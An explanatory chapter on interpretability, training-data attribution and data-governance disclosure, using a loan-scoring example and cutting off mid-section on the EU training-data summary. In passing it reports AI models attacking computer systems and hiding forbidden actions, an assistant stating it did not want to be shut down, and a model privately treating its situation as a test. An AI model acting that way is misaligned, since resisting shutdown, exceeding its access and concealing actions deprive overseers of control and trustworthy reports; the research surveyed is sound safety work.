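A feature that is active whenever a text mentions debt may have no effect on how the model handles debt. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature's value and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Suppose a small network has learned the four loan scores, and a researcher suspects that it counts points in the applicant's favour. The researcher finds an internal value that matches this count (0, 1 or 2) in each case, and is 1 for our applicant. The researcher then runs the network on our applicant again, but replaces this value with a 2 copied from an approved applicant's run. If the score rises to 70, the network uses the value as a count. If the score stays at 40, either the network ignores the value or another route through the network makes up for the change.

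A circuit consists of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for mapping circuits in Anthropic's models. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the outputs of the layers that process information within each token position. A feature found at one layer can contribute to the predictions for all later layers. Substituting the transcoder for the original layers gives a "replacement model" built from features that people can often name.

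For a single prompt, the method then works like this:

1. Run the original model and keep its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, fixed. Add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that the outputs match exactly.
2. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature $s$ on each later feature $t$ as $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
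3. Remove the features that matter least. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
4. Name the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. Change features in the original model and compare the results with the map.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the effects in step 2 additive, so there is no need to average over orders as with Shapley values. But it also means the map can't show why the model moved information from one token to another.

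### How a model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "36+59=". They found several parallel routes. One handles the last digit and includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other routes estimate the sum with varying precision, and one group of features represents "about 92". Together these give 95. The model therefore combines something like the lender's lookup table with rough estimates, and almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that, when asked how it did the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

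Interventions mostly confirmed the map. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened, the estimates of size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. That looks like the right tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91 instead. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

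Swapping one concept for another inside the model is a cleaner test. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They then suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model didn't use the Texas features to reach "Austin", although it also has a parallel shortcut that skips this step.

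Such results are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The replacement for a smaller 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%. Without error terms, the 18-layer model's replacement chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that were very easy for the original to predict. Adding error terms makes the replacement match the original on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms.

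The maps predict a good deal about the original model. One feature's influence on another in the map had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. Predictions about the effects of a change were reasonably accurate one layer later but became much worse over further layers. Some of the tests can't fail, because the procedure fixes the layers up to the point of intervention at prescribed values. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

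### When several mechanisms fit

An intervention can rule out one explanation and still leave several others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. More than one explanation met the field's usual criteria. Different circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal values.

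For the loan network, this means one research team could report a formula and another a count, each with supporting experiments. Something similar happens in real models. Ameisen and colleagues used two versions of their tool to trace how a model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The version that treats each layer separately showed a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter account is much easier to read, but it gets the mechanism wrong if the original model passes the information along step by step.

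Méloux and colleagues suggest that an account of a model's mechanism may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This standard works well for an engineer who wants to stop a fault. It works less well when a regulator accuses a lender of using postcodes, because the lender could offer a rival account that fits the same tests. The two sides would then have to find an intervention for which their accounts predict different results.

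### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. Single autoencoder features did far worse. Combinations of about 20 features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

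Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the test measured the wrong thing. A probe needs a known target and labelled examples, so a lender could train one if it already suspected that the network was using postcodes. Without a particular suspicion, the lender needs a list of what the network represents, which a probe can't supply. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. The defenders seem right about discovery, but showing that the model uses a feature found this way still requires an intervention.

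### From one prompt to the whole network

Each circuit map explains one token of output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and pruning often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. A general account would have to cover every prompt, much as the loan formula shows what will happen to every applicant.

Researchers could try to read an account of the mechanism from the weights, without running any prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain one obstacle in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A network's features have to share a limited number of channels, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. The connection looks important in the weights, but it has no effect when the model runs, or even does harm. Turner and colleagues went back to a single-layer transformer to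 study these weights, which suggests that the field is still far from reading a large model like a program.

Cammarata's essay argues that networks are "already clean" and that the field misread its main evidence for tangled networks. InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) had one main job. Much of the remaining mixture came from neurons extending a concept in small steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

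If this is right, researchers can study the network itself instead of an error-prone replacement. However, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The summary also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

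Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's of 0.01% describe different things, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name, and acknowledges that the result depends on how one treats weak activations and what one considers a single function. Hilton's figure is about how the model works as a whole.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

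Even Anthropic's interpretability team found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanism. In December 2026, Lindsey said the team had moved over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One practical reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers need methods that examine activations directly. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators can't wait for a theory of the whole network to find out what drove a particular decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

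One newer tool translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from only that description. Reinforcement learning rewards a close match. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its text.

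The resulting text is easy to read but may contain details that the activation doesn't support, because training rewards a good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings by independent methods. Other tools work more directly from the activations. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers, and the October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that discards groups of activations with poor readouts. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis for monitoring models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

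Making the change means conceding much of what critics have said about complete accounts, but looking inside a model can still be useful. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a colleague's note swayed a loan decision needs to find the note's effect in the activations and test it, but doesn't need to understand how the same model translates poetry.

### Access, cost and a standard

Most of the work on an interpretable model happens before anyone uses it. The developer has to choose meaningful features, search for a good model and check each term with people who know lending. If the lender then publishes the model, an applicant or a regulator can read it without special equipment.

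Reverse-engineering a network requires internal access, meaning permission to examine the model's parameters and intermediate values. The interventions also require permission to change those values during a run. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this for models with downloadable weights. Anthropic released software for producing circuit maps of such models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions of the work by researchers from five organisations. Outsiders studying a closed model depend on its developer. The developer could run an auditor's experiments on its own machines without handing over the weights, but the auditor would then need some assurance that the developer ran them on the right model.

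Training a cross-layer transcoder also has a significant cost, according to Ameisen and colleagues, although researchers can reuse the trained transcoder for many prompts. They found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automatic ones, and that no automatic method grouped features well enough for all their purposes. A small lender is unlikely to have the computing power or staff for this work.

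Researchers also need to state in advance what would count as a sufficient account, and they rarely do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. Ameisen and colleagues offer a starting point by separating three questions: whether people can understand the features, how much of the output the account covers, and whether the original model uses the mechanism described. For a loan network, a standard could specify which applications the account must cover, how far its scores may differ from the network's, and which internal changes it must predict the effects of before anyone tries them.

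The standard of proof should depend on the claim. One well-tested circuit is enough to show that the network used a postcode to refuse somebody. To show that it never uses postcodes, the lender would need an account of every route from the address to the score, including routes no one has thought to look for.

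## How can a model's behaviour be traced to its training?

Someone who understands every term in the lender's formula may still not know where the −10 came from. The answer lies in the training run, and knowing the training algorithm doesn't supply it. In its simplest form, the algorithm that trains neural networks fits on one line:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,g_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps. The gradient $g_t$ shows how the loss on the current batch of examples responds to a small change in each parameter, and $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. Two developers can both follow this rule and end up with models that treat the same applicant differently, because much else shapes the result:

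- the mix of training data and the order in which the examples come up
- the objective, meaning what the loss measures
- feedback on the model's outputs from people or other software, usually in later stages of training
- the random seed, a number that fixes the initial parameters and the shuffling of the data
- the point at which the developer stops.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that if the same data can produce different models, the data can't explain the differences between them. They therefore separate two questions. The first is how changing the training data would affect models on average. The second is how it would have changed one particular model, given the same seed and order of examples. The first question matters to a lender deciding which records to collect, and the second to an applicant who was refused a loan.

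### Removing an example and training again

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Only 2% of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified were in this field. The ideal test is to remove an example, train again in the same way, and compare the new model with the original.

Suppose the lender rated each past loan from 0 to 100 by how well the borrower repaid it. Because the formula has four parameters and there are four kinds of applicant, the best-fitting version gives each kind the average rating of past borrowers of that kind. Ten past borrowers had sufficient income and a default. Eight have a rating of 50 and two have a rating of 0, so the average is 40. Without the two zeros, the average is 50, the −10 disappears from the formula, and the lender approves our applicant.

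Removing only one of the two loans raises the score to 44.4, which still means refusal. Someone testing one loan at a time would conclude that neither changed the decision, although together they did. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, mention such group effects as one reason researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out ideal. Another is that its results are very sensitive to randomness in retraining.

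Testing every group is impractical because even ten borrowers form 1,023 groups, and each would need its own training run. For a large language model, even one extra run is usually too expensive, so researchers estimate the result instead.

### The influence-function estimate

Hampel described influence functions in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They estimate how a model's best parameters would change if a training example were removed. The method calculates how the parameters would respond to a very small reduction in the example's weight, then extrapolates linearly to its full removal.

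Let $J(w)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples and $w^*$ the parameters that minimise it. Taking a little weight $\epsilon$ away from example $z$ means minimising $J(w)-\epsilon L(z,w)$ instead, where $L(z,w)$ is the loss on $z$. At $\epsilon=1/n$, the example has no weight left. The new minimum $w(\epsilon)$ has zero slope:

$$\nabla J(w(\epsilon))-\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,w(\epsilon))=0$$

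Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$\frac{dw}{d\epsilon}=H^{-1}\nabla L(z,w^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{-z}\approx w^*+\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,w^*)$$

The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction around the minimum. An example therefore has a large influence if its loss has a large gradient in a direction where the average loss curves only slightly.

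A one-parameter model that learns the mean of 2, 4 and 9 with the loss $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ outputs 5. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature is 1, so with three data points, the estimate after removing the 9 is 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. The true answer is 3. The estimate is too high because it assumes the output falls at a constant rate as the 9 loses weight, when the rate actually increases.

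The same thing happens at the lender. Removing either of the two bad loans is estimated to raise the score by 4 points. Adding the two estimates correctly predicts that the score would rise if both were removed, but only to 48, which is still a refusal. Retraining the model without either loan gives a score of 50, which is an approval.

### Why neural networks are harder

For an average of $n$ numbers, the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with a thousand examples the error is 0.1 per cent. Large datasets make this error negligible, but the derivation also assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions.

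Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated five sources of error. Three of them dominated:

1. Retraining from a fresh start can lead to a quite different solution, while the estimate only describes the neighbourhood of the existing one.
2. To make $H$ invertible, researchers add a constant to it, which also keeps the estimated parameters close to the old ones.
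3. Developers usually stop training early. Further training then changes the network anyway, whether or not they have removed an example.

The other two, the straight-line approximation and the approximate inversion of $H$, mattered much less. Bae and colleagues also tested the estimates on five networks that classified handwritten digits. They removed single training examples, retrained from scratch and compared the change in test loss with the estimated change. The rank correlations were between −0.08 and 0.12, so the estimates were practically useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

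The influence estimates did, however, agree much better with the results when Bae and colleagues adjusted the finished network to respond to the removal of one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. The rank correlation was then between 0.52 and 0.99. They conclude that influence functions are accurate, but for a different question from the one people thought they were asking. That is a fair defence for someone looking for mislabelled examples, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what the lender would have decided if two loans had never been in the records.

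### From small networks to language models

$H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too big to store for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part of $H$ separately from much smaller matrices. This let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

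The training text was then the bottleneck, because calculating a gradient for every passage would have cost as much as the original training, millions of dollars, for each question. Grosse and colleagues either searched only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, or processed dozens of questions together. The first method misses passages that are related in meaning but not in wording.

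They asked why an AI assistant had said that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a piece of science fiction in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Influence was generally spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a few of them. Surprisingly, a passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer.

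These findings are suggestive, but they don't establish where the assistant's reply came from. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the adjusted-network quantity that Bae and colleagues proposed, not against retraining. They searched only part of the training text and left out some of the parameters. They also calculated the influence scores for the model before it went through the further training that produced the assistant.

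### Working backwards through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the assumptions about a minimum by treating the whole training run as one long formula. It starts from the output being explained and works backwards through the run. At each step, it loads the parameters and the batch of examples, then calculates how slightly changing each example's weight would have changed the output. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the exact influence function for that run, but using it to predict the effect of removing examples still requires linear extrapolation.

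To test it, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared predicted with actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Removing as much as 20% of the data made the predictions less accurate, as expected of a straight-line approximation.

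Tracing each output this way takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. That is practical for a short fine-tuning run, but hardly for the main training of a leading model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by tracing weighted mixtures of outputs and estimating the individual results from those. They checked the predictions for 500 outputs of a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters against 300 retrained models. Tracing every output separately gave a correlation of 0.995. Tracing mixtures lowered it to 0.55 with 100 backward passes and 0.39 with 50.

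Random removal is also a fairly easy test. Passing it is little evidence that a method can find the two loans in a large archive that decided a case. To test that, researchers have to remove the examples the method ranks highest. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports such a test, with full retraining after the top 20, 50 and 100 passages were removed, but for only four outputs.

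### Do the methods find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by deciding in advance what the right examples were. They took a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the sentences containing it from the training text, and trained a second model on the rest. Where only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. Their models were small, with training texts of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The best results for the larger ones were:

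| Pattern or fact | Example | Removed sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | There are few cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
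| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | the same | 26% |

Many of the misses were not really errors, because a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Other misses are harder to defend. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two elements, such as Paris without France, and 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

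The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a fact has a definite source in the training text. Of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported well enough, the Wikipedia model got 20.5% right. A new model, trained after a filter removed the supporting sentences, still got 17.3% right. The filter must have missed some of these sentences, but a model can also get a fact right from related facts or by guessing a common answer.

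In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on invented facts, so the model could only have learned them from the researchers' own documents. For example, they taught Qwen3.5-4B that a made-up function always returns a certain value. With one document per fact, a popular method, TRAK, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's success to almost nothing.

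Two causes turned out to be fairly simple. The methods average over a whole document, although only a few words in it carry the fact. And the usual loss makes an example's gradient shrink as the model becomes more certain:

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the finished model gives to the correct word. At $p=0.99$, only a hundredth of the signal is left, so the words the model has learned best get very little credit. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

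The change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. With TRAK, the change of loss increased the resulting drop in accuracy on the facts from 8 points to 40. With EK-FAC, both changes together increased it from 30 points to 46. This is good evidence that the corrected scores identify documents that matter, and it means that many earlier scores missed most of them.

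### Text that matches and text that matters

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for exact phrases from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents that contain each. The largest model's training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, but a search takes about 4.5 seconds on average because an index holds the text in sorted order.

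Matching a model's output to its training data is useful for checking facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open a matching document and look up the web page it came from. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output, or as evidence that the output is true. In another example, a line of arithmetic in OLMo's solution to a competition problem also occurs in its later training data. Any correct solution might contain that line, so the match doesn't show that the model copied it.

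In the loan case, a search for borrowers like our applicant would return all ten people with sufficient income and a default, and all would match equally well. But only the two with a rating of 0 lowered the score, while the other eight raised it. Conversely, a text search would have missed the story of the man in the desert, because it shares hardly any words with the assistant's reply about shutdown.

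Small changes in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source of a code snippet first after someone renames the variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

Text search is still a strong alternative to other ways of tracing behaviour to training data. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, an ordinary keyword ranking found the removed sentences for reflexive pronouns every time, and it also did well on the invented facts. A developer looking for the documents behind a fact with a distinctive name might reasonably start with text search, then remove the documents it finds and retrain a small model to see whether they mattered.

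### What released weights leave out

Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. Outsiders can run such a model, inspect its internals and train it further, but they can trace very little of its behaviour to its training. They can calculate a gradient for any passage they have, but they don't know whether the passage was in the training data. Estimating $H$ also requires the training data or a substitute, and nobody can check how the substitute affects the result.

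A fully open model comes with its data, code and intermediate versions as well. Each of these allows different work:

| What the developer releases | What outsiders can then do |
|---|---|
| Final weights | Test the model's behaviour and score passages they already have |
| Training data | Search for matches and rank real training passages by estimated influence |
| Training code and settings | Remove data and train again, usually on a smaller scale |
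| Checkpoints (saved versions from during training) | See when a behaviour appeared and use methods that follow the course of training |

*Dolma* (2024), which presents the training text of an early OLMo model, compares that model with StableLM 2, a model of similar size that scored higher on tests of science questions and common sense. StableLM 2's developer had not shared the composition of its data, so outsiders could not work out how much of the advantage came from the data.

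Retraining takes a lot of computing even when a model is open. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 graphics-processor hours, and Yu and colleagues used about 2,400 for their main comparison, both with models far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders will mostly have to experiment on small models and hope that large ones learn in similar ways. Grosse and colleagues found that training examples influence larger models in more abstract ways, which is a reason for caution about generalizing from small models.

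### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Much of what users notice about a model comes from the stages after the main training. Fine-tuning on example answers is the easiest of these to study, because the datasets are small and repeating the run is practical. Even so, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting examples. The paper therefore tests rewriting the answers in influential examples, and compares this with deleting the same examples or giving them extra weight.

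Tracing behaviour is harder when a model is trained in several stages. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to multi-stage training, but it compares the accuracy and speed of methods only on a single stage and a model with about 1.6 million parameters.

Methods that trace behaviour to individual training examples are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. Influence functions start from a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, and a person or a program scores them. Removing one early attempt changes the model, which then makes different attempts later and receives different scores. Working out how training would have gone without that attempt therefore takes more than deleting it from a dataset. Grosse, Ilyas, Chen,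 Sindlinger, Yu and their colleagues all tested their methods on other kinds of training. OLMoTrace searches data from the reinforcement-learning stage, but a match there doesn't show which attempts earned rewards.

Researchers can trace a behaviour to the training stage as a whole by comparing versions of the model from before and after it, or by changing the reward. Chen, Benton and colleagues did this in their study of written reasoning, as did Wang, Low and colleagues in theirs. This is less precise than identifying individual training examples, but it may be enough for a developer who has to decide which stage to repair.

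### Records of a training run

None of these questions has an answer if the developer has thrown away the evidence. A general description of the dataset is not sufficient, because the methods need the examples themselves. The developer has to keep at least the following:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did the model train on this example? | The final data, after filtering and the removal of duplicates, with an identifier for each item |
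| What would have happened without it? | Code, settings, software versions, random seed and the order of the batches |
| When did the behaviour appear? | Checkpoints, including the internal state of the training algorithm |
| Did feedback cause it? | The outputs that people or programs rated, the ratings, and the instructions for rating |
| Did reinforcement learning cause it? | The model's attempts, their scores, and every version of the scoring program |
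| Which run produced the model in use? | A link from the released version to its run, and the reason for stopping there |

With MAGIC, the developer stores only a few intermediate training states at a time and recalculates the others. This works only if the run can be repeated exactly, so extra storage can't make up for a lost seed or batch order.

The records should also cover mistakes, such as OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought.

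The behaviour of simple models is much easier to trace to their training. Sheh and Monteath point out that a decision tree can retain information from its training, such as how well the examples support each rule. The lender could do the same by noting next to the −10 that it is based on ten loans, two of which had a rating of 0.

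## What must be disclosed for data governance to be inspectable?

"We refused you because of the default" is a faithful explanation of our applicant's refusal, but it doesn't reveal that the default belongs to a stranger with the same name. The error shows only in the data's provenance, the record of where the entry came from and what people or programs did to it. That record must be more specific than "source: credit bureau". An inspector needs something like "copied from the bureau's file on 3 March, matched on first name and surname", which shows that nobody compared the dates of birth.

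Errors in credit files are common. When the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers check their credit reports for a 2012 study, about one in five found an error that a credit bureau then corrected. About one in twenty had an error serious enough to make a loan more expensive. Matching records to people by name alone harms some groups more than others. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2021 that surnames vary less among Hispanic, Black and Asian Americans, so strangers' records are more likely to end up in their files.

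Changing D to 0 in the applicant's file may not fully correct the error. If the lender has already copied the file into the records it will use to build its next formula, the applicant's repayments will count as those of someone with a default, and the new formula will be slightly wrong about people who really have one. The lender can fix this only if it knows which copies exist.

### Accurate data that measure the wrong thing

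An entry can be correct and still mislead. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The developer had trained it to predict patients' medical costs as a stand-in for their need for care. But Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

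The model didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so neither a feature attribution nor a test of its accuracy on costs would have exposed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they knew which outcome the model was trained to predict (its label) and had separate measurements of the patients' health. A one-line disclosure that the model was trained on costs would have let a physician ask whether costs reflected health equally well in both groups, but answering that would have required the health data too.

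Missing people are harder to notice because no row in the dataset represents them. The −10 in the loan formula comes from ten past borrowers with sufficient income and a default. Suppose 100 such people had applied and a loan officer had turned 90 of them away. If the officer picked the ten most reliable applicants, the formula is too generous to people like the other 90, but if the officer picked friends, it may be too harsh. The ten records look the same either way, so an inspector needs the number of refusals and an account of how the officer chose.

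### What an inspector has to see

Mittelstadt suggests that an explanation of training data can cover their source, how someone collected them, their quality and gaps, and how someone cleaned them. That is a good start, but an inspector who wants to find faults and get them corrected needs more. At the lender, a full set of records would look like this:

| Item | What the lender records | A fault it could reveal |
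|---|---|---|
| Source | The bureau, the date of the copy and the rule for matching files to people | A match on name alone |
| Legal basis | The law, contract or consent that permits this use | Data that people gave for another purpose |
| Collection | How past borrowers came to be in the data, and how many applicants did not | The 90 people whom the officer turned away |
| Labelling instructions | How staff turned a repayment history into a rating from 0 to 100 | A zero for someone who paid late but in full |
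| Cleaning | Every rule for changing, filling in or deleting values | Software that treats a missing file as a default |
| Known gaps | Groups with few or no records | A penalty that is based on ten loans |
| Versions | Which copy of the data produced which formula | A correction that never reached the formula |
| Access rights | Who can read or change an entry, with a log of changes | An entry that someone altered after a complaint |
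| Responsible person | A name, and the authority to make corrections | A complaint that nobody has to answer |

Few people should see all of this. The applicant needs their own file, including the matching rule, but should not see other borrowers' files. An auditor needs access to any file, while the public needs only an overall description. Much of the disagreement about disclosure comes from treating these three needs as one.

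### Datasheets and model cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard document for describing a dataset. They took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet on its characteristics and recommended use. In a datasheet, the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. They also state whether anything is missing from individual records and how much the people who collected the data were paid.

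A model card does a similar job for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a short document that covers the model's intended use, its training and test data, and its performance, broken down by group where that matters. The two documents can reveal different faults. In the health case, a model card reporting how accurately the model predicted costs for each racial group would have shown no problem, but a datasheet that described the label as "costs, used as a measure of need" would have exposed the weak assumption.

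Documentation for models and datasets is often missing or incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 pages of model documentation on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that only 44.2% of models had a model card (reported in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Developers who wrote cards filled in the section on training most often and neglected the sections on limitations and evaluation. For datasets, Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou found in 2024 that 86% of the 100 most downloaded had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even for popular datasets, only about 2% of the text covered what users should be careful about.

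A completed section may also contain very little. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, points out that OpenAI and Google described the training data of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 only very briefly in their model cards, much as they had for earlier models. A study that counts completed sections would give both companies credit for these descriptions.

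### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes much of the table above a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 10, the developer's data management must cover the data's origin, the original purpose of any personal data, labelling and cleaning, possible biases, and gaps. The developer must also state what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". In the health case, the developer would have had to write down that costs represent need. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the purpose.

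The developer must include this information in the technical documentation, where the Act explicitly mentions datasheets, but doesn't have to publish it. Supervisory authorities can demand the documentation and the datasets themselves, though they may never do so. For credit scoring, these duties have been postponed to December 2027. Gyevnar and colleagues noted that the 2021 draft left room for developers to certify themselves, and under the final Act, developers of credit-scoring systems still assess their own systems before selling them.

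Article 10 also wouldn't have caught the stranger's default, because it covers the data that developers use to train and test a system, and the lender's mistake was in the data it fed to a finished one. A lender could fully comply with Article 10 for the ten loans behind the −10 and still attach the wrong file to our applicant. Data protection law covers that file and gives the applicant the right to have it corrected.

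### The EU's public summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in. It covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and applies to open-source models too.

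How much detail a developer has to give depends on where the data came from:

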